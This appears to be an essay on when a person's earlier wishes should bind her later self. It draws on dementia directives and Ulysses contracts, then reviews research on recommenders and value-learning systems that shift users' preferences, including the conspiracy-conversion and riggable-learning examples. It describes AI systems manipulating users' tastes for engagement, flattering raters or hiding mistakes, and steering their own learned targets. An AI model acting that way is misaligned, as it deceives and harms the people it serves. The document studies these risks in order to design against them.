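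But the woman may not have reconsidered her old values at all. If she once cared about both independence and family, and the disease destroyed her concern for independence, family now takes priority only because the competing value is gone. Dworkin could describe this as a loss of part of her mind rather than a decision to change it. Jaworska could reply that grief and ageing also change people's values without much reflection, yet those people keep their right to decide. Franklin-Hall (2024) observes in *Remaining True to Ourselves* that people don't ordinarily consult someone's former values to work out what is good for her now.

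Dworkin's argument for precedent autonomy, the authority of a person's past decisions, doesn't support acting on guesses about what a patient would have wanted. He illustrates this limit with the case of Earle Spring, a 78-year-old man with dementia who needed dialysis to survive. A Massachusetts court allowed Spring's family to stop the dialysis because his wife and son believed he would have wanted that. Dresser criticises the court for citing no clear evidence of what Spring had wanted when he was competent, and notes reports that he had told his nurses he wanted to live. Precedent autonomy requires that the patient actually made a decision that contemplated her present circumstances. A choice that merely fits her former habits isn't enough, because autonomy lets people construct their own lives rather than having others do it for them. The same reasoning would apply to software that inferred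 a user's wishes from ten years of clicks.

### Ulysses contracts

In the *Odyssey*, Odysseus wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them not to release him, however much he begs. In a Ulysses contract, named after him in Latin, a person authorises others to override a later wish that she foresees.

In psychiatry, self-binding directives let people consent in advance to compulsory treatment. According to *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives*, the patient signs one with a member of her treatment team and can't revoke it during the kind of crisis it covers. The Netherlands has had legal provisions for them since 2008, but *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* reports that few people have completed one.

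Bipolar disorder suits these contracts especially well. Severe episodes often recur, so patients know from experience what they are guarding against, and between episodes they can say whether they are glad that someone intervened. *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021) analysed the reasons given by 565 people with the diagnosis, 82% of whom supported the idea. Most supporters said that their thinking became distorted when they were ill. Of the 65 who rejected it, 26 defended the validity of their thinking during an episode. The 82% figure may overstate support, since fewer than 6% of the people on a charity's mailing list completed the survey, and the question began by saying that some people think such a statement is a good idea. But the answers show that many patients want others to be able to overrule them.

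Lundahl, Helgesson and Juth (2020), in *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder*, say that compulsory care under such a contract requires sufficient reason to believe both that the patient is unable to decide at the time and that the care will benefit her. They think neither condition is met for this disorder, because patients are generally able to decide even in a crisis and compulsory care may weaken their ability to cope. The patient's earlier agreement doesn't remove either problem.

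*Ulysses Contracts in psychiatric care* argues that a patient's earlier wishes can override her later refusal of treatment even if she meets the usual standard of competence both times. Competence comes in degrees, and she may have been more competent when she signed than when she refuses. Taken alone, this argument would let Marta's rested morning self overrule her tired evening self every day. It is more convincing for the patients the paper discusses, who have severe episodic illnesses and have relapsed before.

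Clear limits also make a contract easier to defend. Odysseus named the danger and what the crew should do about it, and the arrangement ended once the ship had passed the Sirens. He could then judge whether it had been wise. The nobleman's document guarded only against his own change of mind and gave him no later chance to reconsider. A good psychiatric contract should specify the warning signs, what others may do, and when the patient can decide for herself again. Acting on early warning signs is the hardest part in practice, because the best time to intervene may come before anyone can show that she has lost the capacity to decide.

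### Experiences that change the person judging them

Odysseus had good information about what the Sirens would do to him, but the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that people can't know enough about some other experiences to judge them in advance. In *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, Paul (2015) calls an experience epistemically transformative if a person can learn what it is like only by having it. It is personally transformative if it also changes what it is like to be her, perhaps by replacing her core preferences. Paul's main example is having a first child.

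Paul argues that people can't rationally decide whether to have a child by imagining what it would be like. They would have to estimate how valuable the experience would be for them, which requires knowing what it is like, and they can learn that only by having a child. The argument also applies to a decision not to have one.

Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, reply that people can estimate the value of such experiences. For example, someone deciding whether to have children could ask parents with a similar temperament and circumstances. Their claim seems right for many decisions, but the estimate is likely to be rougher than one based on firsthand experience. A woman who writes at 25 that she never wants children accurately records what she wants then, but her note is much weaker evidence of how good her life as a mother would be.

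The later self isn't always a better judge. *Effective Altruism and Transformative Experience* (2021) points out that many parents come to prefer having had the child they have. Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2018) describes Deborah, who is deciding whether to conceive now or in three months. She has a virus that would give a child conceived now an extremely high chance of aggressive cancer at around forty. If she conceives now, she will probably love that child so much that she prefers having had it to having had any other. That later preference seems a poor reason not to wait, because it would be a result of her choice to conceive now.

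### A vote for every self

Pettigrew's own proposal avoids putting either self in charge. Pettigrew treats a person as a collective of past, present and future selves with different values. For predictions about what will happen, Pettigrew uses the person's current beliefs. To judge how good each outcome would be, he takes a weighted average:

value of an outcome = *a* × past value + *b* × present value + *c* × future value

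The weights *a*, *b* and *c* add up to 1. Suppose Marta's selves would value the two jobs as follows.

| Self | Job near home | City job |
|---|---|---|
| Past | 8 | 4 |
| Present | 5 | 7 |
| Future | 4 | 8 |

Which job scores higher depends on how much weight each self gets. With equal weights, the job near home scores 5.7 and the city job 6.3. If the past self gets half the weight and the others a quarter each, the job near home scores 6.25 and the city job 5.75.

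The result also depends on how each self uses the rating scale. If Marta used to give more extreme ratings and would have expressed the same past preference as 10 and 2, the job near home would win even with equal weights. Pettigrew spends a chapter on whether anyone can compare values between selves at all.

The proposal counts old values without giving them a veto, but an AI could exploit it if the weights were fixed. An assistant that has shaped both what Marta wants now and what she will want next year has influenced two of the three votes. To prevent this, the weights would have to depend on how each self acquired its values.

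Which wish to follow should probably also depend on what kind of wish the past self had. In one of Pettigrew's examples, Blandine wanted for years to play in a band, but she has lost all interest in music and now wants to study physics. On the day a university offers her a place, friends invite her to join their band. It would be odd to tell her that she owes it to her younger self to join them. In another example, Fernando can irrevocably commit his pension scheme to donate 10% of his payments to charity after he retires, though he expects that by then he will want to give the money to his children. Unlike Blandine's old wish, his commitment would at least take the later disagreement into account.

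### When an earlier record has authority

The arguments for and against earlier wishes suggest four questions about a record.

1. Did it address the situation the person is now in?
2. Did she mean it to bind her later self?
3. Did she understand what she was deciding?
4. Has she lost the capacity to decide, or did her wish change through an influence she had refused?

A record that passes the first three tests is an instruction, not just evidence of what someone once wanted. But people who can still decide for themselves are normally allowed to cancel their own instructions, so the fourth test matters most when the later wish contradicts the record.

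| Record | Addressed the situation | Meant to bind | Maker understood | Lost capacity or refused influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobleman's document | Yes | Yes | Probably | No |
| Dementia directive | If specific enough | Yes | Often doubtful | Yes, in severe dementia |
| Ulysses contract for mania | Yes | Yes | Yes, after earlier episodes | Yes, if others can establish it |
| Marta's rating of 8 | No | No | Partly | No |

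A refusal to be influenced deserves more respect if it names a particular kind of influence, such as paid promotion, and leaves the person free to change her mind in other ways. The nobleman might say he had refused the influence of age and comfort, but he would have rejected any change of mind, even one based on good reasons. Honoring such a refusal would let people lock themselves into whatever they believed at twenty-five.

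The potential harm from following the record also matters. Delaying a purchase for a week does little harm even if the instruction was a mistake. Withholding antibiotics from a contented woman could kill her, so her directive needs much stronger support, and doubts about whether she understood life with dementia count heavily against it.

Suppose Tomas told a friend in a January message that he loved jazz and wanted a saxophone. His AI assistant kept suggesting choral music, and by June he had joined a choir and found jazz dull. The assistant should go by what he likes now, even though his new taste may well be AI-induced. His message recorded only what he liked that month, he didn't mean it to bind him, and he had never refused musical suggestions. If he later learns that a concert promoter paid for the suggestions, the message may help him see what they changed, but it is up to him whether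 to go back to jazz.

Ines twice lost her savings through online betting. In January, she told her assistant never to help her bet, even if she said she had changed her mind, until she had gone a month without seeing betting promotions and talked to her sister. That spring, the company that runs the assistant began placing sponsored betting tips in its answers. By June, Ines was convinced she could win with small stakes, and she asked the assistant to open an account. She was calm, knew the odds and would have passed an ordinary test of capacity.

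Her instruction still has authority because it covers exactly this request, she meant it to hold against a change of mind, and she knew from experience what betting does to her. The tips are also the kind of influence she had refused. The assistant should decline for now, remind her of the instruction, tell her about the sponsorship and stop showing her the tips. If she has talked to her sister and still wants to bet after a month without promotions, her present wish should prevail, even if her sister thinks it is a mistake.

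If Ines had written "never", the instruction would have given her no way to lift it later. The assistant should still treat it as a reason to pause, remove the tips and ask again later. Enforcing it for the rest of her life would give her January self the kind of power over her later self that the young nobleman wanted over his older self.

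## Can a recommender be penalised for moving people away from their earlier preferences?

Ines left her assistant an instruction, but most people leave a video platform only their clicks, and its recommender serves millions of them at once. Designers can still give earlier preferences some weight by changing what they train the recommender to maximise. In a simulation, a recommender trained this way served its users' earlier preferences far better but got about 30% less engagement. Nobody appears to have published a test on real users.

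### From clicks to a forecast

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues start with a log of the lists a platform displayed and the item each user picked from each list. They represent each item as a row of numbers and each user's preferences as another row of the same length. They calculate an item's value to a user by multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results. They also assume that the chance of a user picking an item rises steeply with its value.

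A neural network then estimates a user's next preferences from her history. The choice rule converts this estimate into a prediction of what she will pick from the next list, and training adjusts the network until its predictions fit the real picks. The training data don't include what users prefer, so a user's "preferences" are whatever best explains her clicks, given the choice rule.

The researchers forecast the effect of a new recommender before anyone uses it by running it on a simulated user. The recommender chooses a list, and the researchers draw the user's pick from the predicted probabilities. They add the list and the pick to the user's history and repeat. Averaging many such runs gives the user's expected preferences at each future step.

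A forecast that starts today would miss any changes an older recommender has already made to her preferences. The researchers therefore train two more networks. The first attempts to reconstruct *p*, her earlier preference, by working backwards from her later picks to her preferences at the start of the log. The second works forwards from there to what she would have come to prefer under a different recommender, which gives an estimate of a version of *q*, her present preference without the system. Neither uses a pre-exposure record. On simulated users, the first network did about as well as an exact calculation that used the true rules of preference change, while the second did somewhat worse.

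### One click, three values

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues don't try to say which changes in preference are good. Instead they name some courses that they trust not to be especially harmful, which they call "safe shifts", and measure how far a recommender departs from them. One safe shift is for the user to keep her initial preferences. The other is the course her preferences would take under a recommender that shows items at random. The distance from a safe shift is

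D = Σ E[*x* · *u* − *x* · *s*]

Here *x* is the item she picks, *u* is her preferences at that moment under the recommender being judged, and *s* is her preferences at the same moment under the safe shift. The dot stands for the multiplying and adding described above, E for an average over possible outcomes, and Σ for a sum over all the steps. The distance is what her picks are worth to her under her current preferences, minus what they would be worth under the preferences she used to have or might have had.

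Suppose two numbers describe each programme. The first runs from bleak (negative) to funny (positive), and the second measures how much crime the programme contains. A viewer starts with preferences of (0.8, 0.6), so she likes comedies, ideally ones involving crime. After some months with the recommender, her preferences are (0, 1), so she wants crime and no longer cares whether it is funny. A random feed would have moved them only to (0.6, 0.8). Tonight she picks a bleak crime drama at (−0.6, 0.8).

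| Preferences used | Calculation | Value of tonight's pick |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 0 × (−0.6) + 1 × 0.8 | 0.80 |
| Initial | 0.8 × (−0.6) + 0.6 × 0.8 | 0 |
| Expected under a random feed | 0.6 × (−0.6) + 0.8 × 0.8 | 0.28 |

The pick therefore adds 0.80 to the distance from her initial preferences and 0.52 to the distance from the random feed.

This distance can be negative, unlike an ordinary distance. If the same viewer picks a funny crime programme at (0.8, 0.6), it is worth 0.6 to her now and 1 to her earlier self, so the distance is −0.4, although her preferences have moved as far as before. The formula measures whether the things she now watches would have suited her earlier self. A recommender could change her taste without being penalised, as long as she kept picking her old favourites. The researchers say that other measures could replace this one.

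For training, they subtract both distances from engagement, which they measure as the value of each pick by present preferences. If each distance gets a weight of one third, the result is

0.80 − ⅓(0.80 − 0) − ⅓(0.80 − 0.28) = ⅓(0.80 + 0 + 0.28) = 0.36

With the equal weights used in the experiments, the penalty is a simple average of the three values in the table. It resembles Pettigrew's vote among a person's selves, except that one of the voters is a hypothetical viewer.

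### What happened in the simulation

The researchers simulated their users because nobody can look up a real person's true preferences to check an estimate. They represented each user's preferences and each item as a direction on a circle. An item was worth 1 to a user if the two directions matched, 0 if they were at right angles and −1 if they were opposite. The researchers trained the networks on a dataset of 10,000 ten-step histories, holding back a quarter for checking.

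Users started out clustered around 130°. The researchers made people choose less randomly when their preferences were near 80° or 270°, and least randomly near 270°. Users who reliably pick their favourite item produce more engagement than those who pick erratically, so a recommender that planned ahead could increase engagement by moving people from 130° to 270°. Under a random feed, people mostly drifted the other way, towards 80°.

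The simulated users expected future feeds to look like the current one, and their preferences shifted towards whatever would make those feeds more enjoyable. All their preference changes were adaptive in the broad sense, since users came to like what they expected to be offered. None of them learned anything about a programme or reconsidered what was worth watching.

The researchers compared short-sighted recommenders, which maximise only the next step's score, with recommenders trained by reinforcement learning, which uses trial and error to maximise the total score over many steps.

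| Recommender | Value by present preferences | By initial preferences | By random-feed preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Reinforcement learning, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short-sighted, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Reinforcement learning, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without a penalty, reinforcement learning got the most engagement, but its users ended up choosing items that scored slightly below zero by their initial preferences. The penalty raised that score from −0.08 to 6.21 and lowered engagement from 7.49 to 5.28. The paper calls the drop in engagement slight, though a platform that depends on advertising might disagree.

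These recommenders trained directly on the simulated users, which would be risky with real people. In a second test, the recommenders trained instead on the networks' imitation of the users, and the researchers scored them by the users' true preferences. The penalty worked almost as well as it had in the first test. Without it, the recommender scored 6.40 on engagement and −1.24 by initial preferences. With it, the recommender scored 5.48 and 5.61.

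The networks were less reliable for evaluating recommenders. They estimated the score of the unpenalised recommender from this second test at 1.48 by random-feed preferences, when the true figure was −1.83. The estimates still ranked the recommenders in the right order, which is what the researchers emphasise. That may be enough for choosing between two designs, but it isn't enough for deciding whether a design is acceptable. A regulator relying on these estimates to fail any recommender with a negative score by random-feed preferences would have passed this one.

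### How much the result proves

The paper's main measure of success is the sum of the three values, which rose from 6.33 to 16.05 with the penalty. The penalised recommender was trained to maximise that sum, so the rise mostly shows that the training worked. The loss of engagement and the finding that click data alone were enough to train on are more informative. An independent test would measure something outside the training objective, such as whether people are glad of how their tastes changed, but the simulation did not include such judgements.

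Estimates of a user's preferences depend on the assumed choice rule. Under the rule in the simulation, the odds of picking one of two equally common items depend on the difference in their values multiplied by how decisive the user is. She picks the better item 88% of the time if the difference is 2 and her decisiveness is 1, or if the difference is 0.5 and her decisiveness is 4. A designer who guesses her decisiveness wrongly will misread a mild preference as a strong one or the reverse, and differences in decisiveness were what made some of the simulated users worth exploiting. The method still worked with a moderately wrong rule, but larger errors made the results worse. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues suggest comparing rules by how well they predict real choices. That would help, though they acknowledge that different preferences can sometimes produce the same choices.

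The random feed is itself an exposure, and what it shows depends on the catalogue. If four fifths of a platform's programmes are crime dramas, the "natural" viewer mostly watches crime dramas. The simulation avoided this by spreading items evenly around the circle.

The order in which people see items can also affect how much they enjoy them. In *A Field Test of Bandit Algorithms for Recommendations*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2023) had paid online participants read comics from five series and rate their enjoyment of each comic from 1 to 9. Two groups saw each series equally often, but in different fixed orders. For one series, their average ratings differed by 0.57 points (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.84) in a session of under half an hour. The difference could be boredom with a repeated series and might have gone by the next day. The researchers had also chosen comics because few people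 have strong feelings about them. Still, if two unpersonalised feeds with the same mix of series can produce different ratings, people have no single set of preferences "without" a recommender.

Even a perfect baseline would leave out what people want to become. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, object that some users like the way a recommender changes them. One of the two researchers dislikes mushrooms but would like to like them. A recipe site that slowly changed his taste would be penalised, because mushroom risotto has little value under his initial preferences and probably under his random-feed preferences too. Ashton and Franklin propose that the system learn people's meta-preferences, their preferences about their own preferences, and ask for consent before changing anything. They concede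 that a recommender might then manipulate the meta-preferences instead. Frankfurt's account of endorsement has the same weakness.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues don't want to stop preferences from changing, but their penalty still gives a recommender some incentive to do so. The three values are easiest to satisfy together when a user's present preferences match her old ones, so a recommender that plans ahead can gain by keeping her preferences as they were. Carroll, Foote and colleagues later found a stronger form of this lock-in in systems that aim only at initial preferences.

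### Taking away the motive

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) propose removing the recommender's incentive to change anyone's preferences. They call parts of the world "delicate" if they are easy to manipulate and hard to write a good scoring rule for, and preferences are their main example. A path-specific objective gives a system credit for the effects of its actions, except those that pass through something delicate.

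They illustrate this with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns 1 point and the short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path, beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in and takes the short way. The path-specific agent calculates its reward as though the person will stay on the path whatever it does, so it gains nothing by pushing and goes the long way round. If the person falls in by accident, however, the agent takes the short way, making use of a change it had no reason to cause.

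Clicks work the same way for a recommender. Suppose a viewer clicks on half of the crime dramas she is offered, and a week of seeing nothing else would raise this to 90%. An ordinary recommender would gain 40 clicks from that week over the next hundred crime dramas. A path-specific one would count 50 clicks with or without that week, so it would gain nothing later from showing her only crime dramas. Unlike the penalty, the path-specific approach also gives the recommender no reason to keep her at 50%, which is an advantage.

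The designers still have to decide which preferences to pretend she has. Farquhar and colleagues suggest using her initial preferences, an assumed rule for how preferences develop, or a forecast of her preferences under a trusted policy, and they use random recommendations as that policy. The first and last options are the two safe shifts, so the same objections apply.

They tested all three options in a simulated recommender, assuming that users grow more interested in whatever they see. Each option slowed the drift in preferences with no meaningful loss of accuracy, but none stopped it. Even a completely random recommender caused some drift, and an accurate one causes more because it shows people the same topics more often. Similarly, the short-sighted recommender in the other simulation had no long-term plan to change anyone's preferences, yet its users' picks still scored only 1.99 by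 their initial preferences.

Removing the motive is therefore enough only if the accidental effects are harmless. Farquhar and colleagues call this condition stability and admit that it is hard to prove. They suggest that political beliefs might be relatively stable, since people already face influences from many directions. The opinion shifts among people who switched to X's algorithm are a reason to doubt this, because they could have happened without X trying to change anyone's politics.

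Such a penalty is also hard to implement because, beyond a single step, experiments alone can't isolate the effects that bypass a person's preferences. Designers need extra assumptions or a simulator they trust, and some way of observing the preferences.

### A budget for influence

A penalty can be outweighed. If a recommender finds a change profitable enough, it will accept the penalty and make the change anyway. Kanwal and Tran propose fixed limits instead. At each step *t*, they compare the average preferences expected under the system with those expected under a baseline policy, and call the gap Δ(*t*). The system must then satisfy two conditions:

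Σ Δ(*t*) ≤ B, and Δ(*t*) ≤ δ at every step

B is a budget for the total, and δ is a cap for each step. Kanwal and Tran describe the cap as a limit on the speed of change, but as written it limits the gap between the actual rating and the baseline forecast at each step. Suppose the baseline forecast for Marta's rating of short hours stays at 8, and δ is 1. The rule allows the assistant to move her rating from 8 to 7 overnight, but doesn't allow it to let her rating slide to 6 over ten years. To limit speed, the rule would have to cap how much the gap grows from one step to the next.

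The budget also counts a lasting change again every month. If Marta drops to 7 in the first month and stays there, the gap is 1 every month. With a budget of 6, the assistant breaks the rule in the seventh month, though nothing has changed since the first. This might be defensible, because a lasting influence is arguably worse than a brief one. But it means that a budget is meaningless without a time limit, and that an assistant that has nearly used up its budget would have a reason to push her back towards 8.

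Averages can hide influence altogether. If designers average the gap across all users, a feed that moves half of them two points up and the other half two points down has a gap of zero. A political feed that polarised its audience evenly would stay within any budget. Calculating the gap for each user would avoid this but require individual forecasts, which are much harder to get right.

Kanwal and Tran also require that people endorse, looking back, how things went. This doesn't help the man who wants to like mushrooms, since a system has to meet every requirement and a welcome change can still exceed the budget. Any flexibility has to come from the baseline. They leave the baseline open, along with the measure of distance and the size of both limits, so their proposal is best read as a list of decisions that somebody would have to make. They report no experiment.

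### What a test on real users would need

*The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026), which reviews research on recommenders, notes that studies of real platforms are limited by company policies and short observation periods, while simulations depend on assumptions that may not hold elsewhere. Work on limiting preference shifts has mostly used simulations. In *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics*, Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues (2024) weighed clicks against harmful content while allowing for changing interests, but they tested this on a partly artificial film recommender that used real data only as a starting point. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) mathematically models people who deliberately ignore some recommendations to protect their own opinions. Under certain conditions, people in the model prefer a recommender that adapts to their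 resistance, even though they then consume less.

*An Offer you Cannot Refuse?* (2023) uses real data, in the form of public book ratings, to examine whether Amazon's recommender has made it harder for people to change their preferences. But those ratings are a small and biased part of the data the recommender uses, and the study involved no penalty. Outsiders can rarely do better, because most platforms keep their systems secret. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) also points to perverse incentives, and a company might understandably not want to publish proof that its own product manipulates people.

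A platform could randomly assign new users to an ordinary recommender, a penalised one or a random feed. Before their first session, everyone would choose between fully described programmes, and months later they would choose again from identical lists. The first choices would be a pre-exposure record for that platform, and could be used to check whether the network reconstructs people's initial preferences correctly, which can't be checked from logs. The random group would show whether the network's forecast of "natural" change is right. The platform should also ask people which changes in their taste they welcome, because the penalty doesn't take this into account.

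*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* suggests that Meta could more simply ask people how much time they would want to spend on Facebook next month, and have the recommender take the answer into account. People would be stating in advance how much they want to use the site, so nobody would have to guess it from their clicks, though their answers wouldn't show whether they prefer comedies or crime.

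## Should a system that learns human values aim at the preferences recorded first?

A system that learns human values usually should not aim at the preferences recorded first. The penalised recommender gave earlier preferences some weight, but a value-learning system could make them its only target. It would then gain nothing by persuading people to want something easier to provide. But those preferences reflect whatever influenced people before the recording, and a system can still change people while giving them what they once asked for.

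### Whose scores to add up

Engineers often represent what a person wants as a reward function, a rule that gives every action a score. In standard models this rule never changes, but Carroll, Foote and colleagues built a model in which it can. At each step the system takes an action, which may alter the person's state of mind as well as the world. That state of mind, written θ, determines how the person would score any action, so they may score the same action differently in March and in June.

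They define θ broadly, to cover beliefs, moods and even hunger, because current methods of learning from human feedback can't separate these from preferences. When Marta finds out about the pension, her θ changes even though she still ranks the possible outcomes in the same order. Kanwal and Tran give beliefs their own variable, which would separate changes in belief from changes in preference. They also propose that a system should never increase the factual errors on which someone's preferences rest. That would rule out lying to Marta about her hospital closing, but it would still allow the system to tell her only the true things that favour the city.

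Suppose the system acts four times, at steps 0 to 3. Let θ₀ be the person's state of mind at the start, θₜ her state at step *t*, and θ₄ her state at the end. R(aₜ, θ) is the score she would give aₜ, the action at step *t*, if her state of mind were θ. The designers have to decide which scores to add up.

| Preferences used | Total that the system maximises |
|---|---|
| Initial | Σ R(aₜ, θ₀) |
| Current | Σ R(aₜ, θₜ) |
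| Final | Σ R(aₜ, θ₄) |
| No-system | Σ R(aₜ, θ′ₜ) |

In the last row, θ′ₜ is the state she would have been in at step *t* without the system. If several states were possible, the formula averages over them. The initial-preference total uses *p*, her preference before exposure, as its target, and the no-system total uses *q*.

Designers often make this choice without noticing. Carroll, Foote and colleagues argue that recommenders trained to maximise clicks over time use current preferences, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. Training a language model on human ratings is closer to using final preferences. People rate an answer after reading it, so an answer can score well by flattering them or hiding a mistake. Developers who learn someone's preferences once and then train a system on that fixed model are using initial preferences. The researchers acknowledge that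 these matches are loose. For example, raters often judge conversations they took no part in, so what sways a rater may not sway a user.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the paper's main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Showing him the theories turns him into a conspiracy theorist by the next step, and leaving him alone turns him back. When he isn't a conspiracy theorist, Bob gives 10 points to being left alone and −100 to being shown the theories. When he is one, he gives −100 to being left alone and 100 to being shown more.

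Suppose Bob starts out ordinary. If the system leaves him alone for four steps, it earns 4 × 10 = 40 points under his current preferences. If it shows him conspiracy theories every time, it loses 100 points at the first step, while he still dislikes them, and then gains 100 at each of the other three, for a total of 200. A system that maximises current preferences will therefore convert him. Under his initial preferences, the same conversion scores −400, so a system that maximises those will leave him alone.

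| Preferences used | Ordinary Bob, left alone | Ordinary Bob, shown theories | Converted Bob, left alone | Converted Bob, shown theories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 40 | −400 | −400 | 400 |
| Current | 40 | 200 | −70 | 400 |
| Final | 40 | 400 | 40 | 400 |
| No-system | 40 | −400 | −70 | −200 |

Aiming at final preferences protects Bob least. Even if the system acts only once, it gets 100 points for converting him and 10 for leaving him alone, because the converted Bob does the scoring.

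The total for current preferences depends on treating a point from one Bob as equal to a point from the other. To protect himself over four steps, ordinary Bob would have to score the theories below −260, and over a year of daily use, below −32,750. Converted Bob could then raise his own scores in reply, as voters exaggerate to get their way. Carroll, Foote and colleagues also give a case in which both selves would rather be left alone. The original self gives 5 points to being left alone and 0 to being influenced, while the changed self gives 25 and 20. A system that maximises current preferences influences the person anyway, because her changed self gives both options higher scores.

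Making the system short-sighted helps in some cases. Over two steps, converting Bob scores 0 and leaving him alone scores 20, and conversion scores higher only from the third step onwards. The researchers prove a more general result for simple settings where a person has two possible states of mind and can't change back. If the changed person's long-run average score would beat the best the system could get without changing her, then a system that plans far enough ahead scores higher by changing her.

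But some influence is rewarded immediately. Clickbait gets a click today and reduces trust later, and only a system that optimizes for longer-term results would account for the lost trust. It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system optimizes. Suppose a recommender chooses one video at a time, picking whichever has the highest predicted viewing time for the whole session. That prediction includes the effects of everything that comes afterwards, so if engineers keep retraining the recommender on its own results, and its predictions are accurate, it will end up choosing as though it had planned the whole session.

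### When the record comes too late

Now suppose another platform converted Bob before anyone recorded his preferences. By his initial preferences, showing him conspiracy theories now scores 400 points and leaving him alone scores −400. The rule that protected him in the ordinary case now keeps him converted. If he began to have doubts, the system would score higher by winning him back. This is lock-in, in which a system holds a person to one set of preferences and makes it harder to revise them later.

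By ordinary Bob's scores, the late record leaves him 440 points worse off, at −400 instead of 40. The problem would not be visible in the record itself, because Bob answered sincerely, the questionnaire measured his preferences correctly, and he had never used the system that now relies on his answers. Many adults could be in a similar position after years of using recommender systems.

The no-system total does better in this example. Without the system, Bob would be back to normal after one step, so converted Bob scores the first action and ordinary Bob scores the other three. The best plan is to show him conspiracy theories once more and then stop, which scores 100 + 3 × 10 = 130 points. But if his conversion would have lasted without the system, the no-system total would also favour keeping him converted. The designers could avoid that by starting the comparison before the first platform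 reached him, but they would need a record from that time or a good reconstruction of one.

Preference records need some updating, since Keswani and colleagues found that models fitted to people's earlier answers can become less accurate. But collecting new answers at regular intervals may not separate authentic preferences from induced ones. If converted Bob answers the questionnaire again next month, he will ask for more conspiracy theories, and the new record will match the old one.

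Even the no-system total can fail if the system updates by making a new plan at every step, with Bob's present state as the starting point. It might show him conspiracy theories now and plan to stop next time. But next time Bob is still converted, so it makes the same plan again and never stops. Carroll, Foote and colleagues list this policy among those they calculated for systems that keep replanning.

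### The reluctant poet

A system that aims at someone's initial preferences can still have a reason to change them, as an example the researchers adapt from Parfit shows. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. Once he lives as a poet, he hates it and rates each further step as a poet −10.

Derek's initial preferences favour a life of poetry, so an assistant that maximises them will push him into that life and keep him there. The assistant will change what he wants but still score outcomes only by his initial preferences, so his later misery won't count.

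A second example is less realistic but makes the mechanism clearer. A man drinks one unit of water a day and would like to drink two, but he always drinks one less than he aims for. The assistant can get him to two units by making him anxious enough about dehydration to aim for three. His score rises from −1 to 0 by his original preferences but is −5 by his new ones, because he is now worried and still falling short.

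Someone who thinks a life can go well without being happy might defend what the assistant did for Derek, since he preferred poetry to happiness. But that defence is weaker once he no longer values being a poet, and it doesn't apply to the anxious water drinker.

Updating the records regularly would help Derek more than Bob. If the assistant asked Derek again after a month of poetry, he would tell it to stop pushing him, and it would stop. Regular updates can therefore correct influence that people dislike afterwards, but not influence that also makes them approve of the result. To detect that, someone would have to ask Bob how he came to his views as well as what he wants to watch.

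### Counting more than one self

The no-system total lets preferences develop as they would have anyway, but it gives the assistant no credit for helping someone change in ways she would not have managed alone. Suppose a pupil hates mathematics and would go on hating it without an AI tutor. Every lesson is then scored by the tastes of a pupil who hates mathematics, so the tutor gains nothing by making her enjoy it.

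The no-system total is cautious, but that does not make it safe. Derek would have gone on dreaming of being a poet without his assistant, so pushing him into becoming one also scores higher on this total. Carroll, Foote and colleagues consider also requiring that a person's preferences develop exactly as they would have without the system, but in most of their examples, only doing nothing meets that requirement.

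They also propose a rule that allows some influence. It gives every state of mind the person could reach a veto over anything worse than inaction:

total for the plan, scored by θ ≥ total for doing nothing, scored by θ, for every reachable θ

Among the plans that pass, the system must choose one that can't be improved for one self without making it worse for another. For example, Taylor is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. The undecided Taylor, the future cook and the future teacher all agree that staying stuck is the worst outcome, so the rule lets an assistant encourage either career but doesn't determine which one.

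For Bob, the only plan that passes is to leave him alone, which seems right. But the rule gives the same answer for Diana, because her scores are identical to Bob's. Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and her AI personal trainer can either nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. She doesn't want the nudge while she is tired, but when she is energised, she wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired.

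Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana but would not want the platform to convert Bob. No formula that uses only these scores can treat the two cases differently, because the scores omit the facts that distinguish them, such as whether the system misled the person or whether the person had signed up to be nudged. A richer model could include such facts, though the researchers doubt that designers could include everything that matters.

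Giving every reachable self a veto also makes the rule stricter as systems become more persuasive. Suppose the assistant could talk Taylor into loving indecision. The contented, undecided Taylor would then be a reachable self and would veto any help with choosing a career, even if the assistant never intended to change Taylor in this way. Kanwal and Tran object that the rule would often recommend doing nothing in practice. Their objection seems right for an everyday assistant, since a user whose assistant does nothing will probably switch to another one. The rule is more useful as a test for a new product. If the product would leave some version of the user worse off, its developers should at least have to explain why that version doesn't count.

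### A target the system can't steer

In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) asked how to stop systems that learn their target while already pursuing it from influencing what they learn. In their example, a child asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and adopts the first answer as a goal. Banking is worth 10 points to a child who wants to be a banker, but medicine is worth only 1 to a child who wants to be a doctor.

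Suppose the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor". The child can then choose the goal by choosing whom to ask. Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process riggable if the learner's actions can change the target it should expect to end up with, and unriggable if they can't.

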